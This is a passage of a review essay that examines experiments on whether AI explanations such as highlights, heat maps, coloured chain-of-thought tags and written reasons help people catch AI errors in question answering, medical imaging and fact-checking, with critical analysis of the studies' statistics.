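Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, used passages of 125 to 175 words from SQuAD, a public set of reading-comprehension questions. BERT, the 2018 model that Lai, Zhang and colleagues also used to judge film reviews, answered the questions. One question was what title Genghis Khan received after his death. The passage gives it as Khagan, but BERT answered "Founder of the Yuan dynasty", which comes right after "posthumously declared" in the passage. One automated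 method highlighted "posthumously declared", so a reader who looked only at the highlighting would have found apparent support for the wrong answer.

To collect human highlights, the researchers had 40 people answer questions and either mark the words that explained their answer or explain it in writing. Some answered wrongly, and the researchers later showed their highlights with wrong answers. The machine highlights came from two methods. Integrated gradients adds up gradients as the input changes step by step from a blank input to the real text. Conservative LRP is a version of layer-wise relevance propagation adapted to models like BERT. By the researchers' measure, machine highlights overlapped with human ones by less than a quarter. To make the machine highlights look more human, the researchers showed only the 15 highest-scoring words, about as many as people had marked.

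In the main experiment, 136 online participants each judged eight answers, four right and four wrong. The researchers didn't tell them how often the AI was right, and said that all answers and explanations came from an AI, although people had written some of them. Each participant saw one of nine presentations, which left only 15 or 16 people per group. After each answer, those who had an explanation rated its quality and helpfulness from 1 to 5 and their mental effort from 1 to 9. At the end, they rated their satisfaction with the explanations and their trust in the AI from 1 to 5.

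| What people saw | Right judgements | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| *First set of answers* | | |
| No explanation | 95 of 120 | 79% |
| Only the AI's answer highlighted in the passage | 86 of 120 | 72% |
| Human highlights | 92 of 128 | 72% |
| Conservative LRP highlights | 87 of 120 | 73% |
| Integrated gradients highlights | 97 of 120 | 81% |
| *Second set of answers* | | |
| No explanation | 87 of 120 | 73% |
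| Sentence copied or paraphrased from the passage | 81 of 120 | 68% |
| ChatGPT explanation | 81 of 120 | 68% |
| Explanation written by a person | 92 of 120 | 77% |

Participants rated highlights from integrated gradients at about 3 for helpfulness and human highlights clearly higher, by 1.2 points. Integrated gradients also scored lowest for quality, satisfaction and trust, although satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly among the groups that saw highlights. Yet participants who saw highlights from integrated gradients judged the most answers correctly.

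These results do not establish that bad highlights help people judge answers more accurately. The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant in either set of answers, and among the five groups in the first set, chance alone would produce differences this large more than a quarter of the time. The group with integrated gradients got only two more answers right than the group with no explanation. Pafla and colleagues say their experiment was too small to detect or rule out the small effects that are usual in this field. The comparison with human highlights is also complicated because people in that group judged answers given by earlier participants, whose mistakes could be harder or easier to spot than BERT's.

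The ratings are more informative about what people like in a highlight. People rated colouring only the AI's answer in the passage about as helpful as human highlights, so they seem to have valued being shown where to look. They also spent significantly longer on answers with integrated gradients than with either of these simpler displays. In the second set, they trusted copied or paraphrased sentences more than ChatGPT's explanations, but both groups judged 81 of 120 answers correctly.

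Ratings also depended heavily on whether the answer was right. Participants rated explanations of right answers higher for quality and helpfulness, and they rated human highlights above integrated gradients on quality only when the answer was right. Pafla and colleagues suspect that people compare a highlight with the words they would have marked themselves, and call this explanation confirmation bias. While preparing the experiment, they noticed that they too were pleased when a machine highlighted the words they expected and frustrated when it didn't.

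### Why distrust paid

Participants who trusted the AI more tended to make less accurate judgements. Accuracy correlated with trust at −0.38, with satisfaction at −0.25 and with helpfulness at −0.26. Trust accounted for only about 14% of the variation in accuracy between people.

The share of answers that were wrong partly explains this. Across all nine groups, people accepted 95% of the right answers and 48% of the wrong ones. Of their 290 mistakes, 261 came from accepting a wrong answer, so being more suspicious could have prevented many mistakes while causing very few.

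Suspicion alone would not have helped, since someone who rejected every answer would have scored 50%, the same as someone who accepted every answer. Suspicion helps if it makes people read more carefully, and it would help less if fewer of the answers were wrong.

Catching errors may also have lowered people's trust, since they rated it after judging all eight answers. A participant who caught all four errors had seen the AI be wrong half the time, and would probably trust it less than someone who missed them all and thought it was always right. If so, a designer who made people trust the system less would not necessarily help them catch more errors.

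Pafla and colleagues speculate that the unconvincing highlights from integrated gradients made people examine the answers more closely. The longer reading times fit this idea, but puzzling highlights might slow people down without making them check the answers any better. The group with no explanation scored about the same, which suggests that these highlights may have had no effect on scores.

The researchers recommend that designers stop calling such highlights explanations and present them as an aid to navigating a text. They think that passages of up to 175 words may have been too short for such help to matter. The texts in the contract experiments were about ten times as long, and readers reported that highlights sped up their search, but their decisions did not clearly improve.

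### Colours that link the reasoning to the question

BERT answered questions by copying a few words from a passage. Later language models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, which gives users much more to check. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) proposed Highlighted Chain of Thought, in which the model highlights the facts it takes from the question and highlights them again where they reappear in its reasoning.

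One test question asks how long fog needs to cover a city 85 miles across if it covers every 5 miles in 241 minutes. The model first repeats the question and puts numbered tags around the key facts, for instance tag 1 around "241 minutes", tag 2 around "5 miles" and tag 3 around "85 miles". It then writes its solution with the same tags. In the step 85 ÷ 5 = 17, the 85 would carry tag 3 and the 5 tag 2. Software turns each tag number into a colour, so a user can quickly see where the 85 came from.

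The model learns this format from an instruction and eight worked examples in the prompt. It writes the colours as part of its text, rather than having a separate method compute them from importance scores, as is done with integrated gradients. The tagged facts may not be the ones that determined the answer.

The format also raised the average accuracy of five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, by 2 to 3 points on four groups of tasks and by 11 points on a group of trick puzzles and modified mathematics problems. When the researchers moved the tags in the worked examples to random phrases of the answers, accuracy fell by about 2 points on average but stayed above that of an ordinary chain of thought. A developer could therefore keep most or all of this benefit and still hide the colours from users. The researchers also tested on people whether to show the colours.

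Sixty-three students each checked ten answers from a pool of 120, half of which were right. Half of the questions came from GSM-Symbolic, a set of arithmetic word problems, and half from DROP, which asks about facts and numbers in a passage. Some students saw the answers with colour highlighting, and others saw the same answers without it. All students had two minutes per answer and could not use scratch paper or outside sources.

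| | With colours | Without colours | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 47.3 seconds | 62.4 seconds | −15.1 seconds |
| Accuracy when the model was right | 84.5% | 78.8% | +5.7 points |
| Accuracy when the model was wrong | 54.8% | 72.2% | −17.4 points |

Students with colours accepted more of both the right and the wrong answers. They accepted 45% of the wrong answers, compared with 28% for students without colours. Their accuracy on the whole balanced set was about 70%, compared with 76% for the other group. They were a quarter faster, but part of the time they saved was probably time the other group spent finding mistakes.

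Nguyen and colleagues report no significance test for these figures, and accuracy varied a lot between students. If the two groups were about equal in size, a rough calculation suggests that chance would rarely produce a 17-point loss but could easily produce a 6-point gain, so the harm is better established than the benefit.

A scoring rule may have exaggerated both differences. When a student ran out of time, the researchers recorded that the student had judged the answer wrong. The group without colours was slower and probably ran out of time more often, which would have lowered its score on right answers and raised it on wrong ones. The researchers don't report how many decisions timed out. But to explain the whole 17-point gap, the group without colours would have had to time out on at least 17 more of every 100 decisions about wrong answers than the group with colours, which seems a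 lot when the average decision took about a minute.

The report of the experiment contains no helpfulness ratings either, so it can't show whether the students who were misled also felt helped.

### When the gain outweighs the loss

Nguyen and colleagues estimate how accurately people would check a model's answers in other settings with the formula

P = M × R + (1 − M) × W

where M is the share of answers the model gets right, R is people's accuracy on right answers and W is their accuracy on wrong ones. Colours raise R by 5.66 points and lower W by 17.38. Gain and loss cancel when

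5.66 × M = 17.38 × (1 − M)

which gives M = 17.38 ÷ 23.04, or about 75%. If the model is right more often than that, colours improve people's overall accuracy. The researchers' own estimates follow this pattern. Averaged over the models and groups of tasks they considered, colours would improve checking by about 3 points. On SpartQA, a set of questions about spatial relations on which the models were right only 59% to 72% of the time, checking would get about 2 points worse.

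These estimates overstate the benefit of the colours because they leave out the option of accepting every answer unread. With a model that is right 90% of the time, people would judge 81.5% of the answers correctly with colours and 78.2% without, but someone who accepted every answer would score 90%. By the same formula, people with colours do better than someone who accepts everything only if the model is right less than about 78% of the time. So colours help, and checking is still worthwhile, only when the model is right about 75% to 78% of the time.

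Checking makes more sense if accepting a wrong answer is twice as bad as rejecting a right one, but the break-even point for the colours then rises from 75% to 86%.

All this assumes that people would behave as they did in the experiment. A newer model may make errors that are harder to notice than the errors of 2024 models.

### What the colours could not show

Some of the wrong answers that students accepted help to explain the loss. In the fog problem, the model chose the right calculation, 17 times 241, but gave the result as 4,100 instead of 4,097. In another problem, Arash has ¥90 towards a festival that costs ¥420, and a youth club will pay a fifth of the cost. The model calculated the club's share, ¥84, but did not subtract it, so it answered ¥330 instead of ¥246. Nguyen and colleagues note that the model had highlighted the right facts.

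When a model copies the numbers from a question correctly but uses them incorrectly, the colours show that the numbers in the reasoning match those in the question. A user who checks only this will miss the mistake. To find it, she has to work out the answer herself.

For a question about American football, the passage described three field goals by the same kicker in the fourth quarter, but the model highlighted only two and answered "2". To catch the error, a user would have had to notice the third field goal in the uncoloured text, which is less likely when other parts of the passage are coloured.

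In *QED* (2020), raters judged a system's answers after being told that it was wrong about half the time. One group of 116 also saw highlights linking phrases in the question to phrases in the passage that referred to the same thing. People had made these links by hand to imitate a system that reasons this way, so the links were probably cleaner than a real system's. Even so, later researchers described the improvement in raters' accuracy as marginal.

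### Evidence that users have not seen before

In all these experiments, users could already see the text they needed. An explanation can add more when it includes text they haven't seen.

*What can AI do for me?* (Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2018) tested this with Quizbowl, a trivia game in which a question appears word by word and players interrupt as soon as they think they know the answer. They gain ten points for a right answer and lose five for a wrong one. The AI searched Wikipedia and old quiz questions for the text most similar to the question and proposed that text's subject as the answer. Players could see its ten best guesses with scores, extracts from the texts it had found, highlights on the words in the question that matched those texts, or any combination of these. The system worked by matching words, so the highlights showed quite directly how it reached its guesses. The analysis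 covered 30 quiz enthusiasts, who answered 1,983 questions, and 30 online workers, who answered 600.

The extracts helped the online workers most. The highlighted words were the single aid that helped the enthusiasts most, and seeing them together with the extracts helped even more. The model's own key words were therefore useful as well as the outside evidence, but it took expertise to make the most of them. An enthusiast who sees "poll tax" and "Mexican-American War" highlighted may think of Thoreau at once, whereas someone who has never heard of his refusal to pay the tax gets little from the highlighting.

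Both groups answered earliest with highlights. With the AI's help, the online workers interrupted about as early as the enthusiasts, but they were right less often and were worse at telling good suggestions from bad ones. The enthusiasts knew enough to recognise a bad guess and ignore it, much as people did with film reviews.

González, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA*, studied a situation closer to everyday use, in which people ask a voice assistant or search engine a factual question. The system, among the best of its time, found an answer in Wikipedia. Online workers each accepted or rejected 40 answers, half of them wrong. They earned 15 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one. There were seven groups of 75 workers. One group heard only the answer, and the other six also learned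 how confident the system was.

| What people heard or read | Accuracy | Found the responses helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone, spoken | 57.2% | 50% |
| Answer and confidence, spoken | 68.1% | at least 80% |
| With a passage, spoken | 70.4% | at least 80% |
| With a summary written by a person, spoken | 71.3% | at least 80% |
| With one sentence of evidence, spoken | 75.6% | at least 80% |
| With one sentence of evidence, on screen | 74.7% | at least 80% |
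| With a passage, on screen | 77.6% | close to 90% |

One spoken sentence of evidence raised people's accuracy by 7.5 points over the confidence score alone. This result is more impressive than any for highlights on reviews, where a confidence score worked as well as the coloured highlights. People accepted more of the right answers, and the share of wrong answers they accepted fell from 40% to 34%. When the evidence was on screen, they accepted 30% to 32% of wrong answers, but this comparison is less reliable because no group saw the confidence score alone on screen.

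The researchers think evidence worked because it gave people information they didn't have. Few people can say from memory whether an answer about a patron saint is right, whereas a highlight on a beer review only marks words the reader can already see.

The result probably overstates how much evidence would help people in daily use. The researchers removed questions that the system answered correctly but with evidence that didn't support the answer. Such cases occur in practice and would lead people to reject correct answers.

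Ratings reflected the largest difference in performance between groups but not most of the others. Half of the workers who heard only the answer found the responses helpful, compared with at least 80% in every other group. But people who heard a confidence score found it about as helpful as others found a sentence of evidence, even though the sentence led to clearly better decisions. González and colleagues concluded that ratings can track performance when the differences are large but are unreliable when they are small. In *What Else Do I Need to Know?* (2023), people given background information accepted fewer wrong answers from a question-answering system, yet their average satisfaction was slightly lower (2.91 against 3.13). That drop was not significant, so the safest reading is that people did not notice, or did not value, the help.

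Evidence could also mislead people. When asked for the patron saint of adoptive parents, the system answered Saint Anthony of Padua and quoted a sentence that described him as a Portuguese priest and friar. Many people accepted the answer, although the sentence had nothing to do with adoption. Plausible text of this kind accounted for 60% to 65% of their errors. In most of the other errors, the evidence shared words with the question. For example, the system answered that 30 teams play in baseball's National League. The evidence people heard or read contained the right answer, since it said that 30 teams play in the National League and American League, "with 15 teams in each league".

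## Marked regions on medical images

Checking a diagnosis against an X-ray takes training, whereas any careful reader can check an answer against a short passage. An arrow or a patch of colour may draw a doctor's attention to a shadow she had missed, but she still has to decide what the shadow means. How much the mark helps may therefore depend on how well she reads X-rays without one.

### Arrows beside correct diagnoses

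In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues asked 223 physicians in the United States and Canada to diagnose eight patients from chest X-rays. Of these, 106 were radiologists, who specialise in reading medical images. The other 117 worked in internal or emergency medicine, where doctors often read X-rays but have had little formal training in it.

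The physicians received a short history of each patient and advice in the form of written findings and a diagnosis. For half of the patients, arrows on the X-ray also pointed to the area that supported the diagnosis. About half of the physicians read that the advice came from an AI called CHEST-AI, and the rest read that it came from an experienced radiologist, Dr S. Johnson. In fact, a senior radiologist on the research team had prepared all of the advice, including the arrows.

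Physicians rated their confidence in each diagnosis from 1 to 7. They also rated the quality of the advice on four questions: how much they agreed with the findings, how useful the findings were, how much they trusted the source and whether they would consult it again. The analysis covers six patients and excludes two others, one because the X-ray was normal and had nothing to mark, and one because a technical fault hid the arrows.

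| Change | Accuracy | Quality of advice, 1 to 7 | Confidence, 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrows added, other physicians | +5.7 points* | +0.24* | within 0.10 |
| Arrows added, radiologists | +3.4 points | +0.11 | within 0.10 |
| AI label instead of human, other physicians | +4.2 points | −0.04 | +0.06 |
| AI label instead of human, radiologists | +3.2 points | +0.02 | +0.32* |

*Statistically significant.

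Arrows made physicians who weren't radiologists more accurate and raised their quality ratings, but did not make them more confident. The AI label made radiologists more confident without a clear gain in accuracy. The paper's abstract states that physicians rated AI advice higher than human advice, but the results show no detectable difference.

Radiologists may have gained less from the arrows because they had little room to improve, or because they already knew where to look from the written findings. They were right in 94.6% of cases when the advice was labelled as AI and came with arrows. The other physicians were right in 86.8% of cases in the same condition, close to the 88.0% for radiologists who saw advice labelled as human without arrows.

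The evidence for arrows is weaker when the advice is labelled as AI. In the researchers' statistical model, arrows multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 2.3 for advice labelled as human and by about 1.3 for advice labelled as AI. This difference could be due to chance.

The more serious limit is that all the advice was correct. Gaube and colleagues counted a diagnosis as accurate if the physician agreed with the advice, with or without a slight modification, so a physician who always agreed without looking at the X-rays would have scored 100%. Overreliance could not occur, so the experiment can't show whether arrows help physicians reject wrong advice or make them more likely to accept it. One of the four quality questions also asked about agreement, which would tend to make quality ratings rise with accuracy.

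The researchers chose correct advice to test an ideal case. In their earlier experiment with the same X-rays, some of the advice was wrong, and physicians often failed to reject it. Those physicians rated correct advice from the AI at 4.96 on average, compared with 5.28 in the later experiment, where the AI made no mistakes. Ratings of correct human advice were almost the same in both experiments (5.28 and 5.26). Physicians in the earlier experiment seem to have rated the AI's correct advice lower because of its mistakes in other cases.

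### Heat maps from a biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested wrong advice directly in a 2023 experiment published in *JAMA*. They examined whether clinicians would notice that a model was biased if they could see which parts of an X-ray it relied on. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make their models' logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it.

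The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was the cause. They judged two patients without AI, six with a model's predictions and one with advice from an imaginary colleague. Of the participants, 226 also saw a heat map on the X-ray with the predictions.

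Three of the six sets of predictions came from an ordinary model and three from a biased one. The trial's registration, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, describes three biases, and each participant saw one. One model always gave a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, another of heart failure for patients with a body mass index of at least 30, and a third of COPD for patients whose X-ray had been altered by a filter. Each model predicted the other two diagnoses normally.

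Without AI, clinicians were right in 73% of their judgements. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, reported these changes from that baseline:

| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 points (about 76%) | +4.4 points (about 77%) |
| Biased | −11.3 points (about 62%) | −9.1 points (about 64%) |

Heat maps recovered only about a fifth of the accuracy that clinicians lost when they used the biased model, and the trade news site Healthcare Dive reported that this improvement was not statistically significant. The gain with the ordinary model was even smaller, at 1.5 points, and could also be due to chance. But heat maps did not increase the loss of accuracy from wrong advice, whereas coloured facts seem to have done so for the students who checked a language model's arithmetic.

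The bias was visible in the heat maps to anyone who could interpret them. For the pneumonia bias, the researchers used a model they had trained to predict age, so its heat map highlighted the collarbones, ribs and spine, where bone density indicates age. The map showed fairly accurately what the model relied on, but bones are a clearly implausible basis for diagnosing a lung disease, which ought to make a clinician suspicious. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had expected clinicians to notice and was surprised that they didn't.

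A coloured collarbone shows that the model used the wrong part of the image, but a clinician has to infer that the model was responding to age. The filter behind the COPD bias would be even harder to recognise, because no particular part of the body would explain it. Bias is also a pattern across many patients, and each participant saw only three biased predictions, alongside normal ones for the same patients. Clinicians may have mistaken the odd colours for a display fault or not looked at them closely. People reading contracts likewise seldom used highlights to catch a wrong verdict.

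Most of the lost accuracy came from clinicians diagnosing conditions that patients did not have. Clinicians who followed the biased predictions would be expected to make this error, because the predictions all overstated the likelihood of disease.

### Specialists and small gains

Experiments on whether specialists get more from a heat map have had mixed results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of such experiments, describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone and 87.7% with an AI's prediction. Adding a heat map from SmoothGrad, a gradient method that averages the results for several slightly altered copies of an image, raised this to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain. They read under the three conditions in sequence, so even that 0.8-point gain may partly reflect practice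 or a second look.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) found that explanations improved dermatologists' diagnoses. In one of its two experiments, balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to cancers and harmless lesions, rose from 84.0% with AI predictions alone to 86.3% when explanations were added. The gain was statistically significant when the researchers combined both experiments. It did not depend on experience, which doesn't fit the idea that explanations mainly help less skilled people. But all 61 participants in that comparison were dermatologists, so even the least experienced knew far more about skin than an emergency physician or a patient.

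### Heat maps, similar images and prose

Doctors and patients can now also get written explanations. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared these with heat maps, similar images and predictions alone. *Nature Medicine* published the work in August 2026, according to Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026).

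In the first of two experiments, 623 members of the public decided whether each of 12 skin photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or a nevus, an ordinary mole. Everyone saw an image model's prediction and its confidence score. The prediction was right for ten photographs and wrong for two. One group saw nothing more, a second also saw a GradCAM heat map, and a third also saw similar photographs with the same diagnosis as the prediction. The fourth also read reasons written by GPT-4V, a 2023 language model that can process images. GPT-4V had not made the prediction, so its reasons could be plausible without reflecting how the image model reached it.

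| What people saw | All photographs | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +4.8 points | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With heat map | +5.5 points | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar photographs | +6.3 points | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With written reasons | +7.7 points | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The figures are changes in accuracy compared with people's judgements without AI. Adding heat maps to the prediction made almost no difference, whether the AI was right or wrong. Written reasons raised accuracy much more when the AI was right and lowered it much more when the AI was wrong. The extra loss when the AI was wrong was statistically significant, but only narrowly. Each person saw only two wrong predictions, so the last column is the least precise. In the student drop-out experiment, written explanations also changed far more minds than highlights did.

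Xu and colleagues suggest that written explanations persuade people because they link what is visible to a conclusion, whereas people have to interpret a heat map for themselves. For one harmless but irregular mole that the AI had classified as melanoma, GPT-4V's explanation included the words "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Doctors look for asymmetry in melanoma, and someone without medical training can't easily tell that it means little here. The researchers add that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone, so more cautious explanations might mislead less.

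Three dermatologists scored the explanations for correctness and informativeness. When the AI was right, the advantage of written reasons over heat maps and similar photographs was more noticeable for low-scoring explanations, so people were not responding only to good arguments. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an account of the same study, reports that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

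In Xu and colleagues' results, wrong advice reduced people's accuracy slightly more when it came with similar photographs than with heat maps. They still recommend considering similar photographs for the public, because the photographs encourage people to compare. Similar photographs did better at exposing errors in the meal experiment, but most people know food far better than moles, and the mole system showed only photographs that supported its prediction.

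On average, adding written reasons to the prediction still improved accuracy. If *a* is the share of predictions that are right, the change in accuracy is 4.8*a* − 6.5(1 − *a*) points, which is zero when *a* is about 58%. This AI was right 83% of the time, and at that rate written reasons prevent about 3.7 errors for each one they cause.

That ratio is reassuring only if the errors are about equally serious. The AI helped almost entirely with harmless moles, on which accuracy rose by 11.1 points. Since half of the photographs showed melanoma and accuracy rose by 6.1 points overall, the gain on melanomas must have been only about 1 point. Sparing someone an unnecessary visit to a doctor is worthwhile, but it would not make up for many missed cancers. People were also 75.8% accurate with the AI's help, when they would have scored 83.3% by copying its answers.

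### Primary care physicians and their confidence

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had a harder task. They could list up to three diagnoses for each photograph, and the four main conditions were mixed with 30 others. Their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without AI and about 33% with it. The prediction alone helped most, raising accuracy by 25.8 percentage points. Predictions with written reasons raised it by 17.7 points, but the difference between the two could easily be due to chance.

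Wrong AI predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them. Expertise may have helped, but the physicians' accuracy started at 11.5%, so it could not have fallen much. They also rejected a lot of good advice, since the AI was right in about 79% of cases. With AI, their three diagnoses included the correct one about 60% of the time, so they often seem to have listed the AI's suggestion second or third.

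The researchers gave the same task to 320 medical students to separate the effects of expertise and difficulty. More of the students were "deferential", meaning that they were right only on photographs where the AI was right. But a student who ignores the AI and doesn't recognise the disease also counts as deferential. A simple count of overreliance has the same weakness.

The prediction alone produced the largest gain in accuracy, but the physicians' confidence rose significantly only with heat maps and written reasons, by about 3 points each. A hospital that asked its doctors which display made them most confident would therefore learn little about which one most improved their diagnoses.

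Written reasons did, however, make confidence a better guide to accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with written reasons and 0.08 without AI. Part of this increase may have come from the task rather than the explanations, since confidence can't track accuracy closely when almost every answer is wrong. But even when the AI was wrong, physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better with written reasons than with the other displays. Among the public, written reasons weakened the link between confidence and accuracy when the AI was wrong.

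Some participants decided before seeing the AI's advice, and others saw the advice first and then reconsidered with it hidden. Final accuracy did not differ detectably between the two orders in either experiment. But among physicians who read written reasons, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the advice came first. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's.

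## Fact-checking with the source documents at hand

When members of the public judged moles, written reasons swayed them more than heat maps did, but they could check those reasons only against the photograph. A reader checking a news claim can compare the AI's verdict with the documents behind it. A fact-checking tool can show these documents, explain the verdict, or do both. Warren and colleagues gave their 208 participants access to the documents throughout and varied only the explanation.

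### Using the verdict or doing more research

Participants imagined that their job was to release assessments of whether claims were true. For each of eight claims, they chose between "Use AI prediction" and "Do more research". They had five minutes per claim, after which the documents and the explanation disappeared and they had to decide. The claims came from professional fact-checking websites, and the AI was right about half of them.

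| Claim, shortened | AI's verdict | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 86% of Americans support background checks for all gun buyers | True (right) | 76% |
| A satanic-themed hotel is opening in Texas | False (right) | 67% |
| A scone can equal a third of recommended daily calories | True (right) | 35% |
| A windmill could never generate the energy invested in building it | False (right) | 31% |
| All tea bags contain harmful microplastics | True (wrong) | 73% |
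| Lagan Valley is one of the least wooded areas in Northern Ireland | False (wrong) | 78% |
| Ronaldo was the only European captain without a rainbow armband at Euro 2020 | True (wrong) | 29% |
| The top issue for college students is the economy | False (wrong) | 49% |

(In one place, the paper's appendix gives the AI's verdict on the last claim as "True", presumably by mistake.)

The certainty score was designed not to indicate whether the AI was right. It averaged 52% for the right verdicts and 57% for the wrong ones. Participants still used 62.6% of the verdicts with a high score and 46.5% of those with a low one. Favoring high scores didn't help them, because half of the verdicts at each level were wrong. It would help with a system whose score does reflect its accuracy.

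### Explanations that quoted the evidence

The explanations were numbered paragraphs that quoted key phrases from the documents. None of the participants saw coloured text, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about highlights.

The tea-bag claim shows how the two kinds of explanation differed. One document, by a tea company, says that most brands use bags with 20–30% plastic but that some bags, including its own, contain none. The verdict explanation quoted the part about most brands, left out the exception and called exposure to microplastics "nearly universal". The uncertainty explanation quoted the exception and said that it made the AI less certain. The control group read only that the AI had judged the claim true, with 73% certainty.

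The model based its uncertainty explanations on pairs of phrases that agreed or conflicted, such as a phrase in the claim and one in a document. A separate step had picked the pairs that most influenced the model's certainty. These pairs resemble the linked highlights that Sun compared with highlights on single words, but participants read sentences about them instead of seeing colours. The researchers lightly edited the explanations, for example to make them equally long.

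Some of the results were hard to follow. For the windmill claim, the model treated a match between the fragments "expended to" and "invested in building" as a reason for doubt. One participant found some explanations "very contradictory and confused".

The uncertainty explanations nevertheless contained useful warnings. All three listed reasons counted against the verdict for three of the four wrong verdicts and for none of the right ones. Someone who rejected a verdict only when all three reasons counted against it would have made a good decision, meaning using a right verdict or declining a wrong one, on seven of the eight claims. Participants with these explanations made good decisions 69.6% of the time. The rule is easy to find once one knows the answers, and it might fail on other claims. But the difference suggests that many participants did not use the doubts they had read, or did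 not read them closely.

### Higher ratings and similar decisions

| | Uncertainty explanation | Verdict explanation | Restated verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness for the decision, 1 to 7 | 4.98 | 5.12 | 4.70 |
| Helpfulness for judging the system, 1 to 5 | 3.80 | 3.88 | 3.32 |
| Used the AI's prediction, all claims | 51.8% | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| Used it when it was right | 71.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
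| Used it when it was wrong | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
| Good decisions | 69.6% | 68.3% | 68.7% |
| Confidence in the decision, 1 to 7 | 5.78 | 5.70 | 5.78 |

The higher usefulness rating for verdict explanations is unlikely to be due to chance, but the type of explanation had no detectable effect on how often participants used the AI's prediction (p = .164). Participants who saw verdict explanations used slightly more of both the correct and incorrect predictions, so their share of good decisions was almost the same as the control group's.

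Warren and colleagues had expected the uncertainty explanations to reduce overreliance. The published version of their paper, which Sun reprints, includes a separate test of overreliance and reports no detectable difference between the groups (p = .307). By a rough calculation from the published figures, verdict explanations could have lowered overreliance by as much as 5 percentage points or raised it by as much as 13, compared with the restatement. Uncertainty explanations could have lowered it by as much as 13 points or raised it by as much as 6. The experiment is reasonable evidence that neither explanation changed overreliance dramatically, but only weak evidence that they had no effect.

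Ratings did fall along with use of the predictions when the advice was wrong. Participants rated the explanations 5.30 for usefulness and used 73.4% of the predictions when the advice was right, compared with 4.56 and 35.7% when it was wrong. But the drop in ratings was largest in the control group, so it is weak evidence that the explanations themselves helped.

Participants rated the verdict explanations 0.64 points above the restatement on claims they knew nothing about beforehand, and 0.21 points above it on claims they knew something about. Only the first difference was statistically significant. Readers may well learn more from an explanation when the claim is unfamiliar, but they are also less able to notice what it leaves out.

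### What participants opened and what they said they used

Of the 208 participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. The table compares how often participants opened the documents with the boxes they ticked after each decision.

| | Uncertainty explanation | Verdict explanation | Restated verdict | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened all the documents | 55% | 57% | 83% | 64% |
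| Said they used the documents | 64.8% | 71.0% | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| Said they used the explanation | 59.5% | 61.4% | 34.4% | 51.8% |
| Said they used the AI's verdict | 40.0% | 45.8% | 37.5% | 41.1% |
| Said they used the certainty score | 27.1% | 31.0% | 34.8% | 31.0% |

People with a real explanation were much less likely to open everything, yet they reported using the documents about as often as the control group did. The verdict group reported it most often. These participants may have opened only one document, which would still count as using the evidence. The explanations also quoted the documents, so someone who had read only the quotations could sincerely tick "evidence". The two measures are hard to compare exactly because the opening rates cover all eight claims, while the ticked boxes cover single decisions. But the contrast is large enough to suggest that asking people whether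 they used the evidence is a poor way to measure how much of it they read.

The figure of 51.8% for explanations should also be compared with the control group's answers. People in that group said they had used "the explanation" in a third of decisions, although they had only the restatement. Real explanations raised that share by 25 to 27 percentage points.

Reading fewer documents might be a benefit if the explanation summarises the evidence well enough to save readers time without worsening their decisions. Consistent with this, the share of good decisions did not fall detectably in the groups that opened fewer documents. But Warren and colleagues do not report how long each group took, so it is unclear whether the explanations saved time or just replaced one kind of reading with another.

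In the published version, the researchers also compare decisions by whether people said they had used the documents. People used the AI's prediction in 50% of decisions when they said they had used the documents and in 64% when they said they hadn't. When they reported using the documents, they were also slightly more confident (5.82 against 5.62 out of 7) and found the explanation less useful. The average usefulness ratings, printed as 5.36 with the documents and 4.73 without, seem to be swapped, since only the reverse order fits both the text and the overall average of 4.93.

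This comparison doesn't establish that reading the documents made people more sceptical. Participants chose when to rely on the documents, and a doubtful verdict is a good reason to do so. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". The comparison also doesn't separate right verdicts from wrong ones, so the lower rate could mean that participants caught more errors, rejected more right verdicts, or both.

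Participants' comments show how readers could use the explanation and the source documents together. Some treated the explanation as a summary and became suspicious when it did not match a document. One said that reading explanations had sometimes revealed errors in the AI's logic. A reader can find the exception missing from the tea-bag explanation this way, but she has to open the tea company's document and compare the two.

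### Trust and the use of evidence

Participants who scored higher on the ten statements about trust used the AI's predictions more often (a correlation of 0.425). They also said they used the explanations slightly more often (0.26) and the documents slightly less often (−0.29).

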